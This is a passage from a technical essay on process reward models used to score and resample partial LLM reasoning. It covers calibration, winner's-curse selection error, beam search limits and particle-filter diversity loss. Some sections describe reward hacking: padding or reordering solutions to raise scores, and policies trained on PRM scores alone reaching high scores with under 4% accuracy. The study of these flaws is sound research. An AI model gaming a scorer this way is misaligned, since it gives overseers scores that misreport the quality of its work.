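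RL normally makes the policy stronger, so a fixed PRM would tend to underrate prefixes. It would still rank them correctly if every true value rose by the same amount, but training improves some skills more than others. In the arithmetic example, suppose the PRM starts out correctly scoring both the subtraction slip and the mock program at 0.1. The policy then learns to check its subtractions and recovers from the slip 70% of the time, while the programs still succeed 10% of the time. Because the PRM's scores haven't changed, each program still gets as many copies as a prefix with the slip, which is now seven times as likely to succeed.

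The PRM's own error can also grow during training. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that as the policy trains, its text moves further and further from the reward model's training data. One remedy is to keep training the scorer, as ARRoL does. PRIME, described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), updates its reward model using the policy's rollouts and their outcomes. How quickly a fixed PRM becomes less accurate is less clear, because Qiao and colleagues compared separate, fixed policies and did not follow one through training.

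### Overconfidence and its effect on copying

*Know What You Don't Know* shows that the accuracy of one PRM's scores varies with the policy and the problems. It measures expected calibration error, which is the gap between the mean score and the actual success rate, averaged over bins of predictions with similar scores. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had an error of 0.10 with a Qwen policy of its own size and 0.28 with the much weaker Llama-3.2-1B. On the harder AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, the error ranged from 0.24 to 0.51 across six policies. Scores that were too high accounted for at least 96% of the squared error on AIME with every policy.

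Much of this overconfidence may do little harm in resampling, because prefixes compete only with others for the same task. If a PRM overrates all attempts at a hard problem equally, their ranking doesn't change, so beam search keeps the same ones. Random resampling is more sensitive to this error. Suppose two prefixes have true values of 0.5 and 0.1, and the PRM adds 0.3 to both. If weights are proportional to scores, the better prefix should get five times as many copies as the other but gets only twice as many. The added 0.3 cancels out under the exponential rule that Puri and colleagues use.

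Correcting a PRM's overconfidence may not improve selection much. Qiao and colleagues built a PRM with several scoring heads and gave more weight to the lower scores. This cut the average calibration error from 0.257 to 0.186, but accuracy when choosing the best of 16 answers rose only from 55.0% to 56.5%. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) report in *Distributional Process Reward Models* that their correction substantially improves calibration for PRMs that already rank solutions reliably.

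### Length, order and style

Errors that favour one prefix over another for the same problem matter more. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors by changing solutions without changing their answers. They generated solutions to 1,000 problems, put a mistake into half of the solutions, and kept 4,687 after filtering. They then padded the solutions with redundant steps, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, or added words such as "clearly". The correlations below are between a PRM's score and whether the answer is correct.

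| PRM | Correlation before changes | After padding | After reordering | Scores raised by over 10%: padding | Scores raised by over 10%: reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

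Confidence words had less effect, lowering the correlation by at most 0.02. RLHFlow looks robust mainly because its scores had little connection with correctness to begin with.

Padding can raise a score through simple averaging. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, and someone adds m steps with an average of r_new, the overall average changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(r_{\text{new}} - \bar r)$$

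Adding two restatements scored at 0.8 raises a four-step solution's average score from 0.5 to 0.6. This doesn't apply to PATR, which uses only the latest turn's score.

Shihab and colleagues explain the effect of reordering as added noise unrelated to correctness. But their plot for Math-Shepherd suggests that the scores of wrong solutions rose while those of correct solutions barely changed, which would be a shared error in favour of wrong solutions. Invalid solutions may also explain some of the lost correlation, since human checkers judged 11.3% of a sample of reordered solutions invalid. The team removed the flagged solutions, but the checkers saw only 500 of the altered solutions.

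These results seem to contradict those of Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), who found in *Reward Under Attack* that rephrasing a solution or changing its wordiness moved the Skywork and Qwen PRMs' scores by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. The disagreement comes partly from the measures, since a rise from 0.30 to 0.34 is an increase of more than 10% but a change of less than 0.1. For Qwen, Tiwari and colleagues also used the lowest step score, which padding can't raise unless it changes the scores of the original steps. So the evidence for a length bias depends on how a system combines step scores.

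Both PRMs missed serious errors in the same tests. When Tiwari and colleagues paired solutions with unrelated questions, Skywork's scores typically fell by about 0.8, but Qwen's hardly changed. When they inserted false assumptions, Qwen's scores fell sharply for some solutions but stayed almost the same for many others. A resampling system that used Qwen's PRM could therefore keep copying a fluent solution to the wrong problem.

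### Sorting and measuring the errors

These findings include the independent and shared errors described earlier, as well as noise that is larger for some kinds of prefix than for others. This noise can be harmful even when it averages zero, because the kinds of prefix whose scores vary more will have more of the extreme scores.

| Finding | Likely kind of error |
|---|---|
| A judge reaches different verdicts on the same prefix | Independent |
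| Scatter around zero on familiar problems | Independent, unless opposite shared errors cancel out |
| Higher scores for padded or reordered solutions | Shared |
| High scores for solutions to the wrong question | Shared |
| Outdated scores after the policy improves at one skill | Shared |
| Larger errors on unfamiliar problems | Unequal noise, often with a shared upward bias |
| Rough labels for prefixes with uncertain outcomes | Unequal noise |

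*Repeated scoring* is the test that takes the least compute. If a judge samples its reasoning, the spread of its scores for one prefix shows how noisy it is, and averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. An ordinary PRM returns the same score every time, even when that score is wrong, so repeated scoring can't reveal or reduce its error.

Paraphrasing is a better test of an ordinary PRM. The tester rewrites a prefix without changing its reasoning and compares the scores. If the differences scatter around zero, the wording adds noise. If longer versions score higher on average, the PRM has a shared bias towards length. The test misses errors that survive every rewording, such as a high score for mock programs.

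Finding those errors takes *sampled continuations* from the current policy. For each kind of prefix k, the policy writes n continuations from each of many examples. If p̂ is the success rate from one prefix and s its score, the shared error b_k and the noise variance v_k are approximately

$$b_k = \operatorname{mean}(s - \hat p), \qquad v_k = \operatorname{Var}(s - \hat p) - \operatorname{mean}\!\left(\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n-1}\right)$$

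The last term removes the randomness of the continuations. In the arithmetic example, b_k would be near +0.8 for the mock programs and −0.6 for the prefix that adds first. If v_k differs between kinds, the noise is unequal across them. With 100 prefixes of a kind and 16 continuations each, the randomness of the continuations adds at most 0.0125 to the standard error of b_k. But the tester has to think of the kinds in advance and repeat the test as the policy changes.

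Some PRMs estimate their own noise. BetaPRM, from *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), outputs an expected success rate μ and a concentration κ, which is higher when the estimate is more reliable. It then lowers the score by half a standard deviation:

$$s = \mu - 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

When μ is 0.9, the score is 0.85 if κ is 8 and 0.79 if κ is 1, so high scores are reduced more when they are uncertain. But a PRM can still give a wrong score with low estimated uncertainty to text unlike its training data. In Qiao and colleagues' tests, BetaPRM chose slightly better answers than a standard PRM, but its average calibration error was higher (0.286 against 0.257).

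### What average accuracy hides

Published accuracy figures average over all kinds of solutions, whereas resampling mainly copies the highest-scoring prefixes. Suppose a PRM scores 980 of 1,000 prefixes exactly right, including 30 with true values above 0.9. The other 20 are mock programs with a true value of 0.1 and a score of 0.95. The PRM is right about 98% of the prefixes, but 40% of those it scores above 0.9 are badly overrated. Another PRM might make many more mistakes but do much less damage if the true values and scores of the prefixes it misjudged were all between 0.1 and 0.3.

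Standard benchmarks are poorly suited to finding such errors. They test whether a PRM can locate mistakes or rank correct solutions above wrong ones. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that this doesn't show what happens when solutions are built to maximise the PRM's score. When Tiwari and colleagues trained policies on PRM scores alone, scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), likewise warns that a reward model's accuracy in telling good solutions from bad may not predict how useful it is in search or RL.

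A more relevant test would sample groups of prefixes from the current policy, apply the resampling rule, and continue only the prefixes that receive extra copies. If the PRM gives these prefixes an average score of 0.9 but only half of the continuations succeed, it is overrating the prefixes that resampling duplicates, regardless of its benchmark score.

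## Why choosing the highest scorers also selects errors

A PRM can overrate the prefixes it ranks highest even if it isn't biased towards any kind of prefix. A prefix can score high because it is good or because the PRM overestimated it, and the highest of many scores usually reflects both.

### The winner's error

Write the score of candidate i as its true quality plus an error:

$$s_i = q_i + \varepsilon_i$$

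Suppose eight prefixes all have a true value of 0.5, and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of eight normal draws averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 0.64. The extra 0.14 is entirely error. This excess grows with the number of prefixes, from 0.56 standard deviations with two to 2.34 with 64.

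If the prefixes also differ in quality, the winner tends to be better than average too. When quality and error are both normal, with variances τ² and σ², the expected error of a candidate with score s is

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid s] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,(s-\bar s)$$

where s̄ is the average score. The rest of the lead is real quality. With equal variances, half of the winner's lead is error and half is quality, and both halves grow with the pool. So a positive error means that the score exaggerates the gain from selection, but there may still be a gain.

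### How many candidates a noisy scorer can handle

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, propose a limit on the size of the pool. They assume that one of n candidates is correct, that its quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and that all scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The best of the n − 1 wrong candidates then gets a bonus from selection of roughly

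$$B \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$$

The correct candidate gets no such bonus, because it has only one draw. Setting B equal to Δ gives the pool size at which the best wrong score should catch up with the correct one:

$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

In the experiments, a beam search of width k chose among k² candidates, so the widest useful beam would be the square root of n̂, rounded down. The last two columns below come from an exact calculation under the same assumptions, for a pool whose size is n̂ rounded down.

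| Δ/σ | Threshold n̂ | Widest useful beam | Chance that the top scorer is correct | Chance for a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 76% | 50% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 | 71% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 91.0 | 9 | 69% | 1.1% |

A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows a much larger pool. But selection still works well at the threshold, partly because the square-root formula overstates the bonus in small pools. The best of eight wrong candidates gains 1.42σ, whereas the formula gives 2.04σ. At a ratio of 2, the expected scores don't meet until the pool has nearly 30 candidates. Dalal and colleagues rightly call their limit conservative, but they also expect search to degrade performance beyond it. That doesn't follow from their assumptions, under which the top scorer is always more likely to be correct than a random pick.

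The experiments show how much the scorer matters. Three models answered 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using beam search with one of two scorers. The first was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model that wrote it, with more probable text scoring higher. The second was the Math-Shepherd PRM.

| Model | Perplexity: no selection | Perplexity: width 4 | PRM: no selection | PRM: width 4 |
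|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

These results are consistent with the formula but do not test it. Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ, and accuracy with the PRM was highest at the widest beam they tried, so they found no turning point.

The drops in accuracy under perplexity scoring are harder to explain with the paper's theory. On one biology question, the search kept a path to a wrong answer, which scored −3.0405, over a path to the right one, which scored −3.0496. In 44% of 2,770 selections in that subject, the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart. The paper compares such choices to flipping a coin, but choosing at random among the model's own candidates would leave accuracy about the same. If the drops of 4 and 5 points are real (the standard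 errors at width 4 are about 3 points), perplexity must have favoured wrong paths. A shared error is a plausible cause, because generic or fluent text can have low perplexity and still be wrong.

### When a larger pool makes the choice worse

In Dalal and colleagues' model, only wrong candidates join as the pool grows. A policy that samples more prefixes normally finds more good ones as well. Suppose instead that a fixed share p of candidates is good, whatever the size of the pool. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the exact chance that the top scorer of N candidates is good:

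$$P_N = N\,p\;\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G_c}\!\left[H(Y)^{N-1}\right]$$

Here Y is a score drawn from G_c, the distribution of good candidates' scores, and H(Y) is the fraction of all candidates that score below Y. The term H(Y)^(N−1) is the chance that the other N−1 candidates all score below Y.

The direction of change depends on a simpler quantity, the chance that a candidate with score y is good:

$$\eta(y) = \frac{p\,g_c(y)}{p\,g_c(y) + (1-p)\,g_w(y)}$$

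where g_c and g_w are the densities of scores among good and bad candidates. P_N is the average of η over the possible top scores. A larger pool pushes the top score up, so if η rises with the score, P_N can't fall. When both groups have normal errors with the same σ, the ratio of the densities is

$$\frac{g_c(y)}{g_w(y)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta\,(y-m)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where m is the midpoint between the two average scores. This ratio rises with y without limit. However noisy the scorer is, a larger pool never makes the winner less likely to be good.

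*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same condition through the ROC curve, which plots the share of good candidates above a cut-off against the share of bad ones above it. The slope of this curve is the ratio of the two densities. The paper proves that if the slope keeps falling from left to right (a concave curve), a system that redraws candidates until one passes the cut-off becomes more accurate as the cut-off gets stricter. The slope at the far left, where only the highest scores pass, determines the limit that accuracy approaches, and taking the best of N candidates approaches the same limit as N grows. With 30% good candidates and a far-left slope of 10, the limit is 81%.

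A real decline requires a different pattern of errors. The table applies Iyengar's formula to three invented cases. In each, 30% of the candidates are good, and their scores have a mean and standard deviation of 1. In the first case, the bad candidates' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the second, their standard deviation is 2, so they follow N(0, 4). The third is like the first, except that one candidate in a hundred is a bad one that the scorer overrates by 3.

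| Pool size | Equal noise | Noisier bad candidates | Rare shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 40.9% | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| 3 | 47.4% | 38.3% | 46.5% |
| 4 | 51.9% | 37.4% | 50.5% |
| 8 | 61.8% | 31.1% | 58.3% |
| 16 | 70.0% | 22.0% | 62.7% |
| 64 | 81.6% | 6.5% | 58.9% |
| 256 | 88.5% | 0.9% | 39.7% |

In the second case, the highest-scoring candidate is most likely to be good in a pool of three candidates. Its chance of being good drops below 30% in a pool of nine and approaches zero as the pool grows further. Bad candidates score lower than good ones on average, but most very high scores come from bad candidates. A candidate's chance of being good is highest, at 50%, when its score is 1.3. It falls to 26% at a score of 3 and 7% at a score of 4.

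Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that with normal scores this rise and fall occurs exactly when good candidates have the higher mean and bad ones the larger spread. They estimate the pool size at which the best bad score overtakes the best good one as

$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

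where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the good (c) and bad (w) candidates' scores. This is a rough scale and doesn't locate the peak exactly. In the example it gives 1.6. If the bad candidates' standard deviation were 1.5, it would give 7, and at 1.2 it would give about 270,000. A slight difference in noise is therefore harmless in any pool that a training system would use. PATR and TSR's narrowest beam choose among roughly four to eight prefixes at a time, and at those sizes even a standard deviation of 2 leaves a small gain from a single selection.

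Heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous, can also undo the benefit of a larger pool. If errors follow the same power law for good and bad candidates, the winner in a huge pool is the candidate with the largest positive error. As the pool grows, the winner's chance of being good rises at first, then gradually falls back to 30%. It goes below 30% only if bad candidates get more of these enormous errors.

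The shared error in the last column has little effect in small pools, because a pool of eight contains one of the overrated candidates only about 8% of the time. A pool of 256 contains two or three on average, and one of them often has the highest score. Measuring performance in small pools doesn't reveal this problem, since the first and third columns are almost the same at a pool of two. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that results at small scale only weakly constrain results at large scale.

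Model judges often make the same errors. Iyengar tested eight judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and found that a third of these answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Taking a majority vote of nine judge calls instead of using a single call changed the share of problems solved by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the vote raised that share by as much as 4.8 points. The accuracy of the top-scoring answer also depended on the test. When the score combined several judges and reward models, the top scorer was right 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA it was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge call.

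Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the rise and fall of the true reward well known in 2023. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes their experiment, in which a fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges while they optimised against an imperfect one. The gold reward rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, then declined. Later work treats this curve as one of several possible shapes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every score can't cause a decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger.

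### What happens in guided search

Experiments with guided search have found declines in accuracy. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) ran a beam search that kept b of 8b prefixes at each step, and counted a problem as solved if any of the b finished solutions was right. They compared this with b independent attempts, running the search with either a value model trained to predict whether the final answer would be right or a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd step labels. The table gives the difference in percentage points for DeepSeekMath 7B on competition problems, where Level 5 is the hardest.

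| Scorer | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| PRM | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Search helped when it had to produce one solution but hurt when it had to produce 32. Scoring errors may not fully explain this, because 32 solutions from one search can share their opening steps, while 32 independent attempts do not. Yu and colleagues also suspect that noise and missing labels in the Math-Shepherd data weakened the PRM.

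In a cleaner test, Yu and colleagues looked only at the first selection, with up to 256 candidates. They checked whether the scorers kept at least one valid prefix, meaning one that could still lead to the right answer. As the pool grew, more problems had a valid prefix available, but the scorers' success at keeping one barely improved, levelled off or, in some settings, fell. Scoring errors that are independent and follow the same normal distribution can't cause such a fall when the share of good candidates is fixed.

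They also traced the causes of failed searches with the value model and attributed 77% to 89% of the failures to selection, meaning that valid prefixes were available at some step but the search kept none. These percentages probably overstate the scorer's role, because on competition problems a prefix counted as valid if any of 16 continuations succeeded. Like Math-Shepherd's hard labels, this test accepts many prefixes whose continuations seldom succeed, and dropping those may be sensible.

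Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse the same kind of failure mathematically in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They model a PRM's score as the true value plus a bounded bias and independent normal noise. To bound the risk of choosing a non-viable prefix, one that can no longer succeed, they set a cut-off score and consider the probability that every viable prefix scores below it and at least one non-viable prefix scores above it. A weak policy makes both conditions more likely because it produces fewer viable prefixes and more non-viable ones.

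With five viable and eleven non-viable prefixes, a gap of one standard deviation of the noise between the two groups' values, and no bias, the bound guarantees a bad choice at least 10% of the time, and the actual rate is about 25%. The theorem shows that mistakes are unavoidable with a noisy PRM, and Joo and Klabjan show how they accumulate over many steps. The theorem doesn't show that a larger pool makes a single choice worse, which in their model would require a bias in favour of some non-viable prefixes.

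Their remedy is aimed at such biases. If similar prefixes have similar errors, then keeping several near-copies of a high scorer risks multiplying one mistake. The method therefore keeps the m prefixes that maximise

$$\sum_i q_i s_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} q_i q_j K_{ij}}$$

q_i is 1 if the search keeps prefix i and 0 otherwise. K_ij measures how similar two prefixes are in the PRM's internal representation, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, and B sets the assumed size of the error. The penalty is 4B for four identical prefixes but 2B for four unrelated ones, so the search can choose a less similar prefix over a near-duplicate with a slightly higher score.

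Joo and Klabjan compared this rule with an ordinary beam search that used the same PRM. On MATH-500, with a budget of 64 parallel candidates, the rule raised accuracy from 76.6% to 78.8% for one model and from 66.4% to 70.2% for another. They report average relative gains of 17% to 35%, but two sets of only 30 problems inflate these averages. A rise from 8.9% to 16.7%, for example, counts as an 88% improvement.

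Another experiment added independent noise to the scores on 100 problems. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, ordinary beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and the new rule lost 1.4%. This shows that the rule tolerates independent noise, but it doesn't test the shared errors that motivate the penalty.

### When early selection provably helps

If intermediate scores rank prefixes well enough, selecting among partial solutions is far more efficient than selecting among finished ones. Suppose a problem has one correct solution of 50 steps, and the policy takes each correct step with probability 0.8. A complete attempt succeeds about once in 70,000 tries. A search that identifies and keeps the correct prefix at every step only has to find the next step, which the policy produces four times out of five.

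*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of samples a modified beam search needs to keep the correct solution grows at most with about the cube of the solution's length. Known guarantees for best-of-N can require a number of samples that grows exponentially. The modified search scores partial solutions by the policy's own probabilities, estimated from samples, and uses a reward model only to choose among finished solutions.

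Discarding rarely sampled continuations before ranking removes a selection bias. If a continuation with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 appears once in 100 samples, its estimated probability is 1%, a thousand times too high. There are so many rare continuations that some always appear, and they can push the correct prefix out of the beam. In a hard case constructed by He and colleagues, ordinary beam search loses the correct solution at least half the time unless the number of samples per prefix grows with the square of 1/π, where π is the probability of the correct next token. Discarding the rare continuations reduces this requirement to nearly 1/π.

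The guarantee relies on the strong assumption that, at every length, the correct prefix has a higher average log-probability per token than any other prefix. He and colleagues construct a case where this assumption fails and a beam of width one discards the correct solution at least three quarters of the time, no matter how much it samples. Their bound also includes the reward model's error in the final choice, which more sampling doesn't remove. A PRM could take the place of the policy's probabilities only if it also reliably ranked the correct prefix highest, and the failures that Yu and colleagues report show that scorers often don't.

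### Drawing at random weakens the effect of noise

The results so far concern searches that keep the top scorers. Resampling draws prefixes at random with weights w(s), and in a large pool the expected share of good prefixes among the copies is approximately

$$\frac{p\,\mathbb{E}[w(s)\mid\text{good}]}{p\,\mathbb{E}[w(s)\mid\text{good}] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[w(s)\mid\text{bad}]}$$

The weighting rule determines the selection pressure, and the size of the pool doesn't affect it. If weights are proportional to scores, errors that average zero among good prefixes and among bad ones cancel within each group, even if bad prefixes have noisier scores. The mix of good and bad prefixes is then the same, on average, as it would be without noise. The copies still have inflated scores, because prefixes whose errors raise their scores get more copies. With an average score of 0.5 and a noise standard deviation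 of 0.2, the average copy is overrated by 0.08.

Exponential weights, w = exp(λs), do favour candidates with noisier scores. Normal errors with standard deviation σ multiply the average weight by exp(λ²σ²/2), which increases the noisier group's share of the copies. In the earlier case with noisier bad candidates, λ = 1/3 raises the share of good ones from 30% to 34%, while λ = 1 lowers it to 21%. The effect is smaller at the same λ when scores lie between 0 and 1, because the errors are smaller. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 for bad prefixes and 0.1 for good ones, it raises the average weight of bad prefixes relative to good ones by only about 4% under the rule that Puri and colleagues use, with λ = 1. At λ = 5, it would multiply that relative weight by about 2.7.

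Yu and colleagues tried random selection in their own searches, drawing eight of 64 prefixes with weights that grew exponentially with score. They measured how often at least one valid prefix survived when one was available. Random selection improved this rate over keeping the top eight at every weighting strength they tested. With λ = 0.1, the choice is almost uniform, since a prefix scored at 1 is only 11% more likely to be drawn than one scored at 0. Even so, the rate rose by 1.6 percentage points on school-level problems, 6.1 on competition problems and 11.2 on Level 5 problems left out of training. Part of the gain may come from spreading the choices more widely, because only one valid prefix has to survive.

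Drawing samples at random doesn't protect against a shared error, such as the high score for mock programs, because errors in the same direction don't cancel.

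## How repeated resampling removes diversity

Random drawing gives a low-scoring prefix a chance of surviving one selection. But a particle filter makes dozens of selections over a long solution, and a prefix is permanently lost the first time it isn't drawn. So the surviving prefixes share more and more of their opening text, even when the scores contain no errors.

### How many particles really count

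Suppose a PRM scores one of eight particles at 0.9 and the other seven at 0.1. If the system resamples in proportion to the scores, the high-scoring particle has a weight of 0.9/1.6, or 0.5625, and fills 4.5 of the eight places on average. Each of the others has a weight of 0.0625 and is dropped with probability (1 − 0.0625)⁸, or about 0.60. On average, only 3.8 of the eight original particles remain after resampling.

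The *effective sample size* (ESS) turns the weights w₁ to w_N into a single number:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i^2}$$

In this example it is 2.9. With equal weights it would be 8, and if one particle had all the weight it would be 1. The same number follows from the spread in expected copies. If c_i = Nw_i is the expected number of copies of particle i, then

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{N}{1+\operatorname{Var}(c)}$$

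Here one particle expects 4.5 copies and seven expect 0.5 each, so the variance is 1.75.

The ESS depends heavily on the weighting rule. If the weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, the same eight particles have an ESS of 7.1, and the highest-scoring particle gets only 1.9 copies on average. With scores between 0 and 1, the largest weight is at most 2.72 times the smallest, so the ESS cannot fall below about 79% of N.

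The ESS measures how uneven the weights are in one round, not how much text the particles share. Right after a draw, all eight particles have the same weight, so the ESS is 8 even if they are all copies of one prefix. *Path degeneracy* means that all surviving particles descend from one early prefix. Uneven weights speed it up, but it also happens without them.

### Ancestry disappears even with equal scores

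Multinomial resampling, the simplest scheme, draws each new particle's parent independently. Koskela, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems*, trace these parents backwards in time, as geneticists do with family trees. The chance that two new particles have the same parent is the sum of the squared weights, or 1/ESS. This is 12.5% with eight equal weights and 34% in the example with one favourite.

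With equal weights, two particles therefore have to go back N rounds on average to find a common ancestor. For n particles out of N, the theory gives an average of approximately

$$2N\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

On average, it takes about 2(N − 1) rounds for the whole set to descend from a single original prefix, or 14 rounds when N is 8. The formula is an approximation for large N, but an exact calculation for eight prefixes gives 13.6. Most of the loss comes early. On average, 5.3 of the eight original prefixes still have descendants after one round, 4.0 after two, 2.8 after four and 1.9 after eight.

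These figures apply to language models too, because with equal weights the ancestry doesn't depend on what the particles contain. If a system resamples after each step of a 50-step solution, it needs about 26 particles for the average time to a common ancestor to reach 50 rounds. With eight particles, all the finished solutions almost always descend from the same first step.

When prefixes have equal scores, chance alone decides which one survives. Like independent errors, this random selection reduces diversity within individual groups without pushing the policy in a consistent direction.

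*Path storage in the particle filter* (Jacob, Murray and Rubenthaler, 2013) describes the resulting family tree as a trunk, the early history that all surviving particles share, and a crown of recent branches. The paper proves that, with N particles, the average distance back to the common ancestor is at most a constant times N log N, however long the run is. A longer run therefore adds to the trunk but does not raise the bound on the crown. The shared trunk makes the paths compact to store, but when the goal is varied solutions, the extra length adds text that all the solutions have in common.

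Simulations by Koskela and colleagues suggest that the true distance grows only in proportion to N. Their theorem covers a fixed number of particles sampled from an ever larger set, but they saw the same pattern when they traced all 8,192 particles, and similar results with as few as 128. *Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* (2020) later derived the same limiting family tree from a simpler condition.

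When weights are unequal, both proofs need assumptions that language models satisfy poorly. Jacob and colleagues assume that no state gets a weight far above or below the others. Koskela and colleagues also assume that the next state depends only weakly on the current one, but in a language model each state is a prefix that contains all the earlier text. A prefix's high score can therefore carry over to its descendants, so lineages should die out faster than with equal weights.

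### A high ESS can hide a collapse

Suppose the favourite in the example is a mock program with a true value of 0.1, and the seven other prefixes are underrated, with true values of 0.5. If descendants keep the scores and true values of their ancestors, a typical run with proportional weights looks like this:

| Before round | Programs among the eight | ESS | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
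| 1 | 1 | 2.9 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.9 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.2 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 8 | 8.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The ESS and the average score both rise while the chance of success falls. By the fourth round, all the particles descend from the same overrated prefix, so the ESS is at its maximum. In evolutionary computation, the time this kind of spread takes is called the takeover time. Under the rule Golowich and colleagues use, the programs would have no advantage after the first round.

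ESS therefore doesn't show whether the scores are right. A PRM that gave every prefix 0.5 would always produce the maximum ESS but provide no guidance. If the favourite's true value were 0.9 and the others' were 0.1, the ESS would still be only 2.9, even though giving the favourite more copies would be the right decision.

Counting distinct ancestors is a better test for lost diversity, and it takes little computation. *Ancestry Tree Clustering for Particle Filter Diversity Maintenance* (2025) notes that an ancestry tree needs at most two nodes per particle once branches with no surviving particles are removed, and that the work of updating it grows in proportion to the number of particles. For eight rollouts, the system could count the distinct first steps, the distinct sequences of first ten steps, and so on. Checking whether the scores are right still requires sampled continuations.

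### Why weights collapse in large systems

Particle filters had a related problem in weather forecasting, where a single update compares each particle with a very large number of measurements. Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, prove that the largest weight approaches one as the system and the set of particles grow, unless the number of particles grows at least exponentially in the cube root of the system's dimension. This collapse can happen in one update, before any resampling. *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (2008) concludes that the number of particles must grow faster than exponentially in the system's effective dimension to avoid collapse.

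Weights become more uneven as more factors are multiplied into them. If the factors are independent, the logarithm of a weight is a sum whose variance grows with the number of factors. When the logarithms are normally distributed with variance v, the effective sample size (ESS) of a large set of N samples is about N·exp(−v). If each factor adds 0.25 to the variance, four factors leave an ESS of 37% of N, and 20 factors leave less than 1%.

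These theorems don't apply directly to a PRM that gives each prefix a single score between 0 and 1, but the same mechanism appears when a system multiplies the scores of successive steps. If one prefix scores 0.9 at every step and another scores 0.8, the first has 10.5 times the weight of the second after 20 steps. A small but consistent overestimate can therefore give a prefix most of the weight.

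### Random draws slow down early pruning

*A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Puri, Sudalairaj et al., 2025), the first version of *Rollout Roulette*, argues that random resampling protects against imperfect scores. Beam search looks for the highest-scoring solution, whereas a particle filter tries to sample solutions in proportion to their probability under the policy combined with the PRM's scores. An overrated solution then has only as much influence as its probability in that distribution, and less certain prefixes can survive long enough to prove better.

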